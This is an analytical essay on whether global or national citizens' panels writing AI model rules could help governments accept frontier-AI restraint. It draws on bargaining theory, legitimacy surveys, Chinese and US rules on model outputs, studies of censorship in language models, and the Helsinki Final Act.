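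Pooling the votes would protect Brazil better. If a global panel published only its total, nobody could tell how its 26 Brazilian members had voted, so nobody could punish Brazil for their votes. But Brazil's government also could not point to a Brazilian refusal when it wanted better terms. Tied hands help a government bargain only if other governments can see that its country will say no, and the secrecy that best protects the country from threats hides this.

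Protection also fails if the stronger state does not believe that the government lacks control. It might then punish the government for failing to influence a panel that the government could not influence. Schelling warns of a similar problem when a threat never reaches its target, since the threatener may still carry it out, harming both sides.

### A panel that could end restraint

A citizens' decision can strengthen a government's bargaining position by limiting what it can accept, but only if the decision binds the government, other governments can see that it does, and the decision is that country's alone. A global advisory panel meets none of these conditions. A binding global panel can meet the first two but not the third. Its refusal would not be Brazil's, so other governments could not avoid it by offering Brazil better terms.

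A national panel could meet all three conditions. Suppose Brazil's restraint lapses every five years unless a panel of Brazilians votes to renew it, and Brazil's constitution forbids the government to overrule the panel. The other parties would then have to keep the agreement attractive to the panel as well as to the government.

Letting a panel decide whether Brazil's restraint continues might partly solve the problem of promises that weaken over time. Once a government has little to gain by leaving, the other parties can cancel its benefits and expect it to stay. But a panel whose members felt cheated might end the restraint even though Brazil would lose by it. Schelling observed that it can be rational to hand a decision to someone less rational than oneself, because others will then take the threat seriously.

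The threat would still be only as strong as Brazil's ability to build frontier AI, or to join others in building it. If Brazil had no suitable chips or engineers left, the other parties might not offer much to keep it in the agreement. South Korea or Germany could make better use of such a panel, at least in the early years.

The other parties would have good reasons to object. If twenty countries each had a panel, and each panel had an independent 5% chance of ending restraint at the first review, the chance of at least one country leaving would be 64%. One departure could lead to others. A safer rule would let a panel end restraint only if the other parties had broken a specific promise, such as one to provide access to AI models. Brazil could still credibly threaten to end restraint if it were cheated, but it could not use the panel to demand better terms than it had accepted.

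Even a panel with full power to end restraint would not help every government. If Brazilians feared frontier AI and strongly supported restraint, the other parties would expect the panel to renew it regardless of the compensation they offered. Brazil's government might then bargain better by keeping the decision for itself.

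## Legitimacy abroad and credit at home

A citizens' panel could be useful to Brazil's government even if it never improved the terms of the agreement. Other countries and AI companies might follow rules more readily if they thought the people who wrote them had a right to do so. Brazilian voters might also reward a president for signing the agreement, or at least blame the president less for its drawbacks.

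### Why governments let outsiders in

*Explaining the transnational design of international organizations* (2014), by the political scientist Jonas Tallberg and co-authors, examines how much formal access 298 bodies within 50 international organisations gave to groups such as charities, companies and philanthropic foundations from 1950 to 2010. It finds that access grew in every region and every area of policy.

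Governments seem to have given outsiders access more because they were useful than for the sake of legitimacy, which makes this a weaker precedent for a citizens' panel. Access depended mainly on how much an organisation needed what outsiders could provide, how democratic its members were, and how worried those members were about their sovereignty. A health agency, for example, may need charities that run clinics where it has no staff. The study also concludes that earlier research exaggerated the influence of a new norm of participation because of the cases it looked at.

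People chosen by lottery run no clinics and bring no staff or special expertise, and a government could learn much of what they think from a poll. It would admit them mainly for the legitimacy they confer, and few subjects affect sovereignty more directly than frontier AI.

Democratic members may not make much difference either. Tallberg and Vikberg (2025), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, found that the mix of democracies and autocracies in a general-purpose organisation is related to its design. They found no such relationship in organisations with a specific task, such as a body in charge of model specifications. Democracies might therefore not insist on a citizens' panel there, although autocracies might not oppose one strongly.

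### How the European Parliament gained its powers

The European Parliament is better evidence that governments value legitimacy, because they gave it powers they could have kept. Their disputes over how many seats each country should have are a separate matter. The Parliament's 1952 forerunner could dismiss the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community but could not make laws. A 1970 treaty gave the Parliament some control over the budget, and the Single European Act of 1986 gave it a larger role in making laws.

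*The Creation and Empowerment of the European Parliament* (Rittberger 2003) explains these steps as responses to a loss of national control. Governments hand decisions to a European body in the hope of better results, but decision-making becomes less democratic because national parliaments lose control over it. In 1970, for example, the European Community was replacing contributions from national budgets with revenue of its own. Political leaders knew about the imbalance, and strengthening the European Parliament was a prominent way to correct it. According to *A matter of habit?*, this eventually became the EU's standard response to complaints that it was undemocratic.

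Restraint would create a similar imbalance. If Brazil gave up frontier AI, foreign companies would decide how the most capable models available to Brazilians behaved. A Brazilian senator might reasonably ask who had agreed to that, and the government could point to the panel.

European governments pooled their powers to gain trade, prosperity and peace rather than to get a parliament, though the Parliament made the loss of national control easier to defend. A panel could similarly help a government defend an agreement that already offered it enough, but that is different from making up for what an agreement lacks. European governments also gave up control on roughly equal terms. If an AI agreement let Americans go on building frontier AI but stopped Brazilians, a panel would do little to make that easier to defend in Brazil.

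### What people say they want from global bodies

Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera, in *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*, tested whether people would prefer a UN that gave citizens a more direct say. In 2019 they surveyed 7,610 people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States. Respondents chose between imaginary versions of the UN that differed in up to nine respects, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered. Only governments are now represented in the UN's highest bodies. Respondents preferred adding a second chamber of national parliamentarians, and liked a chamber of directly elected representatives even better.

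EJIL: Talk!'s *New Oxford/Dublin research* describes a larger experiment, which covered more than 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2017 and 2021. Support for "the establishment of a world government" was 48% when the question gave no further description. It was 68% among people who read that the government would be democratic, through elections or other kinds of citizen participation, 67% among those who read only that it would deal with global issues, and 69% among those who read both descriptions. Participation therefore added only two percentage points once people knew that the government's powers would be limited. A panel that dealt only with model specifications might likewise owe most of its popularity to its narrow remit.

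People also care about their own country's influence. Good Authority's *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations* reports that Chinese, Russian and American respondents to the UN survey tended to want to keep their countries' vetoes, while respondents elsewhere disliked the vetoes. If people think the same way about AI, a panel allocated by population would probably seem fairer to Indians than to Germans or South Koreans, whose governments' restraint is worth more.

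Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, measured the effect of much smaller pieces of information. They surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in late 2016. Most respondents read a short statement about something good that the UN or the International Monetary Fund did, then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. A control group rated their confidence without reading a statement.

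| What the statement was about | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | 0.53 |
| Efficient decision-making | 0.46 |
| Meetings held in public | 0.43 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | 0.38 |
| Effective problem-solving | 0.37 |
| An equal say in decisions | 0.26 |

All six effects were statistically significant, and the largest was about as large as the gap in confidence between the UN Security Council and the International Monetary Fund. But none of the statements mentioned citizen participation. The closest, about public meetings, had no larger effect than the one about efficiency. The results also varied by subject. Only the two democratic qualities clearly affected confidence in the UN's handling of military conflict, and none clearly did for climate change, although the smaller samples made effects harder to detect.

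Another reason for doubt is that people may not think global governance lacks much democracy. *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* (2024), based on experiments with around 42,000 people in 17 countries, finds that most do not consider it highly undemocratic. They rate it as more democratic than developing democracies, and neither new information nor different framings changed their minds. They do rate their chances to influence global decisions lower than the results, so a panel would at least address the aspect they rate lower.

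These surveys all measure opinions, but the argument about legitimacy depends on behaviour. Dellmuth and colleagues suggest that a popular organisation may find it easier to secure compliance, but they did not test this. Unpopularity can hurt international organisations. *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* cites Brexit and the protests in developing countries over loan conditions, which prompted reform at the international lenders. It is harder to find a government that obeyed a rule only because citizens had helped to write it.

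### Who benefits when AI rules are legitimate

Suppose, though, that a citizens' panel did make everyone keep the agreement more faithfully, and that this was worth 3 to each member in the units of the earlier invented example. That is twice the government's remaining shortfall of 1.5 with the panel. But as with the added safety, only the part that depended on Brazil joining would count. If the panel would be almost as convincing without Brazil, that part might be 0.2.

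Legitimacy could cover the shortfall by itself only if Brazil's staying out would halve it. A country as large as India might have that effect, but most countries that could plausibly build frontier AI would not. Restrained states have more to gain from other countries' good behaviour than the builders of AI do, because they are less able to protect themselves, but this is true of all of them whether or not any one of them joins.

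Much of the remaining benefit would go to whoever still built the models. A company could tell regulators and customers that its model followed rules chosen by a cross-section of humanity. The American government could say the same to countries that resented its lead.

Citizen participation could even leave restrained governments worse off. If people distrusted the arrangement, American companies and officials would have a reason to seek the Brazilian government's public approval, and the government could ask for something in return. A citizens' panel would give those companies and officials another source of approval. The more convincing the panel was, the less the government could ask for in return for its own endorsement.

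Rewarding restraint with extra seats might also make the panel less convincing. At a discussion of global citizens' assemblies reported by the campaign group Democracy Without Borders, Ghassim warned that "any deviation from randomness chips away at legitimacy", because somebody has to decide which groups to favour. Doubling Brazil's share of the panel would be such a deviation. At the same event, Koenig-Archibugi worried that people might see these assemblies as another elite project.

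A consultation run by AI companies would face even more suspicion. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that people need to see how their contributions affected the result. AI models that summarise thousands of contributions tend to understate disagreements and leave out unusual views, and their summaries are hard to check. If a company's own model wrote the summary, the public might give little credit to the company for consulting them, or to a government that had accepted the consultation as compensation.

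### The example of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights

Landemore expects a citizens' constitution for AI to influence governments through reputation rather than courts, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. The declaration has gained influence over decades because governments and campaigners cite it, although she concedes that countries that accepted it violate it every day.

This does let a government use a text it did not write. Suppose a company's model helped police in another country track demonstrators, in violation of the citizens' constitution. Brazil could complain, and citing the constitution would give its complaint more weight than Brazil's opinion alone. A government can therefore quote its citizens even if it cannot control what they say, and the threat of public embarrassment gives it some leverage over the company.

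However, Brazil or any other country could quote the text without having accepted restraint. Membership would help only to the extent that a country outside the agreement sounded hypocritical when it accused others of ignoring the rules.

The comparison with human rights is also imperfect, because governments negotiated the Universal Declaration through their delegates and adopted it in the UN General Assembly in 1948, by 48 votes to none with eight abstentions. A government that voted for it and then tortured prisoners was breaking its own word. If 1,000 people chosen by lottery wrote a constitution for AI, a government could say that it had never agreed to it. Having the UN convene the final assembly, as Landemore wants, might help. Endorsement by governments would help more, but they would probably want to negotiate the text first.

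The benefits of reputation also come slowly. The UN did not adopt the two main treaties that turned the declaration into binding law until 1966, and they took effect only in 1976, 28 years after the declaration. Compensation that slow is of limited use to a government that might lose its ability to build frontier AI within ten years.

### Credit for signing an agreement

A government's gains at home would come sooner. *Why Democracies Cooperate More* (Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff, 2002) explains how a leader can win votes by accepting an international constraint. The paper is about trade, but its reasoning applies more widely.

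In their model, a leader profits from tariffs, perhaps through the support of protected industries, and wants them higher than most voters do. Voters notice when prices rise but cannot tell whether the leader or the world market is responsible, so they sometimes vote out a leader who did nothing wrong. Leaders would like to show that they are not to blame, but a promise to keep tariffs low is not enough, because they could break it without voters knowing.

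A trade agreement solves this problem because other countries will complain if the leader breaks it. Mansfield and colleagues call such an agreement "both a promise and an alarm". If times are bad and no foreign government is complaining, voters can infer, without reading trade reports, that tariffs are probably not the cause. The leader gives up some of the profit from tariffs but is less likely to lose office over bad luck, a benefit that matters more where elections decide who governs. This fits the evidence that, since the Second World War, democracies have been about twice as likely as autocracies to form preferential trade agreements, and pairs of democracies about four times as likely as pairs of autocracies.

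Brazilians might similarly suspect their government of secretly developing AI for surveillance, or of taking risks with it to please a well-connected company. A president could reassure them more effectively by accepting restraint than by giving a speech, because inspectors and other governments would be ready to complain about violations.

This works only if voters want more restraint than their leader does. Mansfield and colleagues say that their model does not cover voters who want higher tariffs than the government. The equivalent for AI would be a public that was proud of its national AI industry and a president willing to close it. Signing would then show voters that the president disagreed with them. Dai (2002), in *Political Regimes and International Trade*, criticised an earlier version of the trade model on related grounds. Dai found that two democracies may or may not agree on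 lower trade barriers than a democracy and an autocracy would, depending on what the decision-makers want.

Even where voters want restraint, the president would get most of the credit for signing the agreement, not for the panel. That credit would come with any version of the agreement, including one that paid Brazil entirely in aid. The panel would add to it only if it made the promise more believable or a breach more newsworthy.

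### Sharing the blame for a sacrifice

If restraint is unpopular, a president may be more interested in avoiding blame than in winning credit. Restraint might mean cancelling a data centre that a poor region had been counting on. The president could put the question to a citizens' assembly first, and then say that ordinary people had studied the evidence and reached the same conclusion.

Whether this would persuade anyone outside the assembly depends heavily on what the government does with the advice. *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) reports an experiment on this with 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. Each read an invented newspaper article about how the Flemish government had decided to spend €10 million on transport. In some versions, a panel of 50 randomly chosen citizens had recommended two measures, and the government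 had adopted both, one or neither. In others, the government had decided without a panel. The researchers picked the measures at random, so the panel's choices were no more popular than the government's.

They then asked about trust, fairness and acceptance on seven-point scales. The table compares the panel versions with an article in which the government decided alone.

| Respondents' view | Both recommendations adopted | Neither adopted |
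|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the process | +0.64 | −0.64 |
| Willingness to accept the decision | +0.45 | −0.53 |
| Trust in the government on transport | +0.20 | −0.26 |
| Trust in the government generally | No clear effect | −0.24 |

Following a panel's advice therefore helps a government about as much as ignoring it hurts. Adopting only one of the two recommendations was also worse than not consulting a panel at all, by 0.15 to 0.32 points depending on the question, though the researchers treat this result as tentative. A similar experiment in Ireland, reported in *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022), also suggests that the gains can disappear when a government does not follow the advice.

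Governments often follow only part of an assembly's advice. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite an OECD review of 55 panels, in which governments carried out all the recommendations of about four in ten panels, some of the recommendations of five in ten, and none of the recommendations of one in ten. If the Belgian effects applied to that mixture, the average change in people's willingness to accept a decision would be close to zero. In a set of 39 Spanish cases of citizen participation, governments carried out all the recommendations in one in ten cases, some in eight in ten, and none in one in ten, which would imply an average loss of 0.13 to 0.26 points. These calculations are rough, because carrying out half of a two-item list is not the same as carrying out most of a long report. Still, a government should not assume that holding an assembly will make a decision more acceptable.

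A panel on AI models carries a risk that the Flemish one did not, because a company or a foreign government might ignore it. Suppose Brazil's president had defended restraint by promising Brazilians a say over AI, and the company then adopted some of their proposals and postponed others, as OpenAI did after its 2025 consultation. Voters might be angry with the company or conclude that their president had made a bad bargain, but nobody has tested which. An older experiment that Van Dijk and Lefevere describe is discouraging. One person divided $20, keeping $17 and giving the other $3. Recipients who had been able to speak beforehand were less satisfied with their $3 than those who had not, and thought the divider less fair.

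The Flemish readers were also judging a panel of fellow Flemings. Van Dijk, Pow and Marien report in *How minipublics can help democracy* that people outside a panel support it and its conclusions when they see its members as "people like them". More than 97% of the members of a global panel of 1,000 would be foreigners to a Brazilian. A national assembly would win Brazilians' support more easily, but Brazil's government can set one up itself.

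Voters also may not want such panels to have power. *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal*, by André Bächtiger and colleagues, reports three identical experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland. People found citizens' panels moderately attractive but were very reluctant to let them make decisions. They wanted extra safeguards, such as more members or large majorities. Support for powerful panels was higher among people who had taken part in one, and among those who trusted other citizens but not politicians. A binding panel would therefore make many voters uneasy, while an advisory one could backfire if the company ignored it. The most popular arrangement may be an advisory panel whose advice is always followed, but Brazil's president could not promise that a company would do so.

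### Attentive voters and secure rulers

All these gains depend on people having heard of the panel. The experiments try to ensure this by showing respondents an article or a statement, but the researchers in Flanders counted only 68% of respondents as having complied with the treatment. Those respondents came from a survey panel whose members were unusually interested in politics. Dellmuth and colleagues note that most people know the large international organisations exist but have little idea how they make decisions.

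An inattentive public would give a president little credit for a panel and little blame if the panel failed. It might notice restraint more easily, because a cancelled data centre means lost jobs in a particular town, whose mayor will talk to reporters. A panel might get similar attention if its members toured the country or if it clashed publicly with a famous AI company, but such a clash would be most newsworthy when the company refused to give way.

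Authoritarian governments have less to gain from public credit. In Mansfield and colleagues' model, a ruler who stays in office whatever the voters think has no reason to reassure them. Real authoritarian rulers do worry about unrest, so some of the effect may survive, but it should be weaker. Yet demand for a global say seems to be greatest where leaders have the least reason to satisfy it. In the experiment on world government that EJIL: Talk! describes, an average of 75% of people in countries that were not fully free supported a democratic world government for global issues, compared with 56% in free ones.

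The two countries with the most to give up, China and the United States, are also unlikely to gain much credit at home. China's government does not face competitive elections. American presidents do, but the United States was the only one of the 17 countries where a majority did not support the proposal, with 45% in favor and 24% strongly opposed. A president who claimed credit for giving a worldwide panel authority over American AI models might lose votes.

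### When credit at home could cover the shortfall

In the invented example, a government that received no voice was 2 short of joining, and the citizens' panel reduced this to 1.5. Credit for signing would narrow the gap in both cases. If that credit was worth 1 to the government, the panel would have to contribute only another 0.5 in credit of its own. If it was worth 2, the government would join without a panel. Citizen participation can therefore change the government's decision only when signing is fairly popular but not popular enough for the government to join anyway.

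The gain also depends on how close the next election is expected to be. Suppose another term is worth 30 to the president in the same invented units. To provide a benefit of 1.5, the agreement would have to raise the chance of re-election by five percentage points. In an evenly balanced race, where the final margin typically differs from the forecast by about four points, that would require shifting the margin by only half a point, or one voter in 400 changing sides. For a president who was 15 points ahead or behind, the same shift would be worth almost nothing.

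One voter in 400 is so few that a panel could plausibly make the difference for a democratic leader in a tight race. For that to happen, voters would have to want restraint, know about the panel and see its advice followed. Brazilians' places on the panel would also have to depend on restraint. Nobody has measured whether a citizens' panel on AI would change any votes, and a shift of a few tenths of a point on a survey scale may not change even one vote in 400.

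Credit at home has another weakness as compensation. The president who signs would get most of the credit, while later presidents would bear most of the burden of restraint. A successor would inherit the restraint, but the panel would no longer be news. The alarm in the trade model might keep the successor in the agreement, since other governments would complain loudly about a withdrawal and voters who still wanted restraint would hear them. But if voters had changed their minds, leaving could be popular.

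## Citizen channels that weaken a rival government's control of information

A government might also want a citizens' panel for its effects in other countries. If 1,000 people from around the world meet to write rules for AI models, some will come from states that censor the news. They will hear evidence that their governments keep from them and may vote for rules those governments would never have approved. A government with a secretive rival could count this as a benefit even if its own voters had never heard of the panel.

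### Two routes past a censor

Suppose the panel is deciding whether AI models should help police identify faces in a crowd. Its Chinese members could question Uyghurs living abroad about their experience of surveillance, which would be very hard to do in China. They might talk about it when they got home, but even 170 or so members would reach very few of China's 1.4 billion people.

An online consultation could reach many more people. Landemore points out that in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. Under her plan, people from different countries would also debate one another.

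The other route is through the AI models themselves. Suppose members from closed states join a majority in favour of a rule that models must answer questions about politics and history accurately in every language. A widely used model that followed the rule would give a student in Moscow an accurate account of the war in Ukraine, even if she knew nothing about the panel. Her government would find it harder to dismiss the rule as foreign propaganda, because Russians had helped to write it.

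Governments have paid to get past censors. The United States funded Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty for most of the Cold War. But some governments would value a new channel much more than others. Poland and South Korea have neighbours whose control of information worries them, while Brazil has no obvious rival of this kind. How much a country values such a channel can also change when its government does. In March 2025 President Trump ordered deep cuts to the agency that funds both stations.

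Like the added safety from an agreement, a citizen channel gives Poland a reason to accept restraint only if Poland would not get the channel without accepting restraint.

### Government rules on models' answers

Article 4 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and forbids content that incites subversion or separatism, or that harms the nation's image. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithms. The rules exempt AI that companies and universities develop but do not offer to the mainland public, which suggests that the government is mainly worried about what people in China can read.

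A national standard that took effect in November 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), adds numerical limits. Developers must sample each source of training data and reject any source with more than 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must avoid all 31 risks on an official list. It is unclear how strictly officials can enforce the more demanding parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release models quickly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an earlier draft as mainly an attempt to stop AI systems from generating content the Communist Party finds objectionable.

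The American government has intervened too, though only as a customer. President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma. Private customers remain free to buy other models. When he signed the order, Trump said other countries did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models either, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

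Guidance from the White House budget office (OMB), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), gave agencies until March 2026 to write its principles into their purchasing policies. In May, the Energy Department's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) told the department's contracting staff how to apply them. Critics disagree about whether the policy is too strong or too weak. The Brennan Center (2025) predicted that the underlying order would promote censorship, while Hickok (2026) complained that vendors could evaluate their own models.

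Under the guidance, agencies may ask a vendor whether it has modified a model to comply with another government's regulations. They would probably be suspicious of changes that a council of foreign governments had voted for, but might worry less about changes from a citizens' panel, at least if the panel's rules seemed politically neutral to Americans.

### Censorship and state media in AI models

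For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times for most models. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while none of the foreign models refused more than 3% of the time. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

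The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were probably not just worse overall. The Chinese model with the fewest refusals was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. Pan and Xu caution that their study cannot prove that the rules caused the refusals. Seven of the nine models date from 2023.

Newer studies suggest that censorship is often harder to notice than a refusal. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, rarely refused to answer, but sensitive material in its written reasoning was sometimes missing from its final answer or appeared there in a form closer to the official view. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that DeepSeek's censorship persists across languages. The censorship also passes to other models trained on DeepSeek's answers, so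 a foreign company could import it unintentionally.

*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. Ten of the models treated these claims much like any other political topic. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of the requests about them, compared with 70% of requests on harmless subjects. The paper attributes part of the results for two Chinese developers to political censorship.

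Western models also omit information. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) used the six official languages of the United Nations to ask 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures. They found refusals or omissions in models from all three groups, mostly suited to the audience in the developer's own country.

A government can also influence foreign models without regulating them, because developers train models on internet text, some of which comes from state media. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched a large public training dataset and found 3.1 million Chinese documents that matched material the Chinese state had scripted or curated. That was 1.6% of the dataset's Chinese documents, but the share reached 24% among those that mentioned certain political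 leaders or institutions.

To test whether state media in training data affects a model's answers, researchers gave Llama 2, an open model, extra training on it. After only 6,400 documents, the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. When annotators compared commercial models' answers without knowing which was which, they judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China's institutions and leaders than the English one in 75% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models were also more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom, though this is only a correlation.

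State-controlled media can also affect AI systems that search the web. According to *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026), 16.7% of these systems' news citations were to state-controlled media when researchers asked questions in a country's own language, compared with 6.0% in English. The problem may be worst in languages with little other text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) estimates that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

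Fortune (2026) notes that the evidence does not show that Beijing set out to manipulate American models. But Waight and colleagues warn that states now have a stronger incentive to use their control of the media for this purpose. These findings also weaken the second route past a censor. Even if a panel required accurate answers in every language, a model could still repeat what it had learned from state media unless developers corrected its training.

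### Models that are more secular than any society

Governments that worry about foreign influence have reason to object to AI models even before a citizens' panel changes anything. According to Landemore, *The Economist*'s 2026 comparison of 25 models with the World Values Survey found that some models were more secular or more individualist than any society on Earth. The models also tended to reflect less moral diversity than exists in the world.

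A citizens' panel could therefore make models less foreign to many people. Religious members, for example, might ask for answers that treated religion with more respect. A religious authoritarian government might welcome that change but fear what the same panel would decide about criticism of its leaders. Whether the panel helped or hurt such a government would depend on what the country's people wanted and which subjects the panel covered.

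A government that wants to weaken a rival's control of information, and fights for the rival's citizens to have places on the panel, would also have to accept how they vote. People who live under censorship may still agree with their government about many things, and they could vote to make AI models more traditional or more nationalist.

### Why a rival would refuse

A channel that weakens a rival government's control of information helps one government for roughly the same reason it harms the rival. If the rival's consent is needed, the rival has little reason to agree. Even if it is forced to accept a channel in principle, it can choose the participants or block the channel later.

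If the rival chose the participants, the first government would have to deal with people its rival controlled, much as American officials at the International Labour Organization had to deal with worker delegates whom communist governments controlled. Poland or South Korea might then regret asking for the panel.

Blocking is easy for a government that already censors the internet. Pan and Xu note that China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023. Article 20 of the 2023 rules allows the authorities to take technical measures against foreign AI services that do not comply. OpenAI and Anthropic also do not offer their chatbots in China, so Landemore's worldwide consultation could reach most Chinese people only through Chinese products. She invites technology leaders in China to take part, but a Chinese chatbot that asked millions of users who should govern AI would be an obvious candidate for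 a security assessment.

People can get around some blocks, for example by running a downloaded model on their own computer. A government cannot switch off that model as it can a website. But countries that had agreed to restrict frontier AI would probably not let anyone release the most capable models for download. The models that censors could not block would therefore be older or weaker, though they might still be good enough to answer questions about history.

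### A package that both governments accept

A rival might accept a channel if it came with something the rival wanted more than to keep the channel out. Suppose a channel benefits government A by 3 and harms government B by 4. B would refuse it, and A could not buy B's consent, because A would pay at most 3 and B would want at least 4.

But suppose A can also make a concession that is worth 5 to B and by which A loses only 1. For instance, South Korea might guarantee deliveries of memory chips that its companies wanted to sell anyway.

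| | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | +3 | −4 |
| Concession | −1 | +5 |
| Package | +2 | +1 |

Both governments gain from the package, although B would have refused the channel on its own. If A needed 2 more to accept restraint, as in the earlier example, the package would be just enough to persuade it.

The channel is still the weak part of this deal because B loses more from it than A gains. Both governments would do better if B compensated A for the concession in some other way. If B gave A benefits worth 3.5 and lost 3.5 by doing so, A would have a net gain of 2.5 and B a net gain of 1.5. A channel should therefore remain in a package only when B has no way to compensate A at a smaller loss to itself, or when A's voters or parliament insist on it.

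B would also have a reason to cheat after receiving the concession. If it blocked the channel completely, it would keep the full 5 and A would lose 1. If blocking half of the channel halved both the benefit and the harm, A would gain 0.5 and B would gain 3. A should therefore prefer a concession it can withdraw, such as ongoing deliveries of chips, to one it can make only once.

### Borders and human rights at Helsinki

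The best-known deal of this kind is the Helsinki Final Act, which 35 countries signed in August 1975. According to the Atlantic Council's *Fifty years later, the Helsinki process stands as a turning point*, the Soviet Union originally proposed the conference that produced it. The Soviet Union wanted other countries to recognise Europe's post-war borders, and the signatories declared them inviolable. Western states obtained promises to respect human rights and to make it easier for families to meet across borders, for journalists to work abroad and for people to read foreign newspapers.

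The agreement was not legally binding, and it contained a promise not to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. Most observers expected that promise to take priority over human rights whenever the two conflicted. The Soviet government claimed a triumph, and many Western critics agreed. Some of them wrongly believed the agreement formally recognised the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. In private, officials in Moscow and some Eastern European capitals argued bitterly over how much they had given away.

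The private worries turned out to be justified. In May 1976, activists in Moscow formed a group to monitor whether their government was keeping its promises, and others in the Soviet bloc followed. The US Congress set up its own monitoring commission over the objections of Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *The Helsinki Final Act*, dissidents compiled thick dossiers of violations, which other governments could raise at follow-up meetings. Kissinger, who had criticized the agreement, eventually changed his mind.

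The Soviet Union responded much as the objection predicts. It arrested the Moscow group's founder, Yuri Orlov, in February 1977, and the group had to disband in 1982. It jammed Radio Liberty throughout these years, and in 1980 it resumed jamming the BBC and Voice of America. Information still got through, but for more than a decade the West received much less than the text had promised.

### How much Helsinki achieved

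Badalassi and Snyder report in *The CSCE and the End of the Cold War* that many historians think the meetings that followed the Final Act influenced the end of the Cold War and the collapse of the Soviet bloc, though some disagree. Bloed (2023), in *Book Review The Final Act*, credits the process with preparing the way for major changes in Europe. He helped to found the Netherlands Helsinki Committee and took part in many of the later meetings, so he knows the process well but is hardly neutral about it.

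The effect of the Helsinki Final Act is difficult to separate from the effects of other events. In the fourteen years between its signing and the fall of the Berlin Wall, the Soviet economy stagnated, Polish workers founded an independent trade union, and Mikhail Gorbachev decided on reforms that his predecessors would have rejected. The Final Act probably gave dissidents better arguments and more protection from abroad, but no one knows whether communist governments would have lasted much longer without it.

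In *The Final Act* (2018), the historian Michael Morgan rejects the common description of the agreement as an exchange of borders for human rights. He argues that it "established the rules for revising" the status quo rather than freezing it. The text allowed countries to change their borders peacefully and by agreement, as Germany did when it reunified in 1990.

If Morgan is right, the Soviet Union received less than it thought. It may also have expected the human rights provisions to do it little harm. In the invented example's terms, Soviet leaders might have believed that they were gaining 5 and losing 1, when the true figures were closer to 3 and 4. The case shows that a government that controls information can accept such a deal, but perhaps only because it misjudged the consequences.

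That would be hard to repeat. Chinese leaders have studied the Soviet collapse closely, and a modern government would expect its opponents to use any opening it gave them. It would probably demand more than the Soviet Union did, or agree only to a channel it knew how to block.

Soviet dissidents had no part in writing the Final Act. It helped them because their own government had accepted the text and then violated it, as it had with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A government that hopes to weaken a rival's censorship could therefore gain more from a short promise the rival has signed than from a long constitution written by a citizens' panel.

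### When participation makes restraint more expensive

Some of the governments that others want to persuade might also control information, as the rival discussed so far does. Several authoritarian states have the money or the engineers to attempt frontier AI, and an agreement that left them out might not be worth much.

A citizens' panel leaves such a government worse off. In the earlier example, a government that received no voice at all was 2 short of accepting restraint. If a panel made it worse off by 4, it would be 6 short. The other parties would then have to find three times as much aid, or other benefits, to persuade it, because they had added a panel that they regarded as a gift. The Kremlin's hostility to 15 exiled Russians with no votes in Strasbourg suggests that the harm to a government could be real even when the participants have very little power.

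Citizen channels can also hurt democratic governments. An American president who bans "woke" AI from government offices might object to a constitution that most of the world considered moderate. An elected government in a religious country might fear that foreigners would outvote its citizens on sexual content. These governments would lose less than a censor would, because they do not depend on controlling what people know, but they might still prefer cash to citizen participation.

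The other parties could make the panel less threatening to a government that censors by limiting it to narrower questions. Members could decide whether to ban AI models from ever helping anyone build a biological weapon, and settle many similar questions, without discussing Tiananmen Square or the war in Ukraine. But narrower questions would also remove most of the panel's appeal to a government that hoped to reach its rival's citizens.

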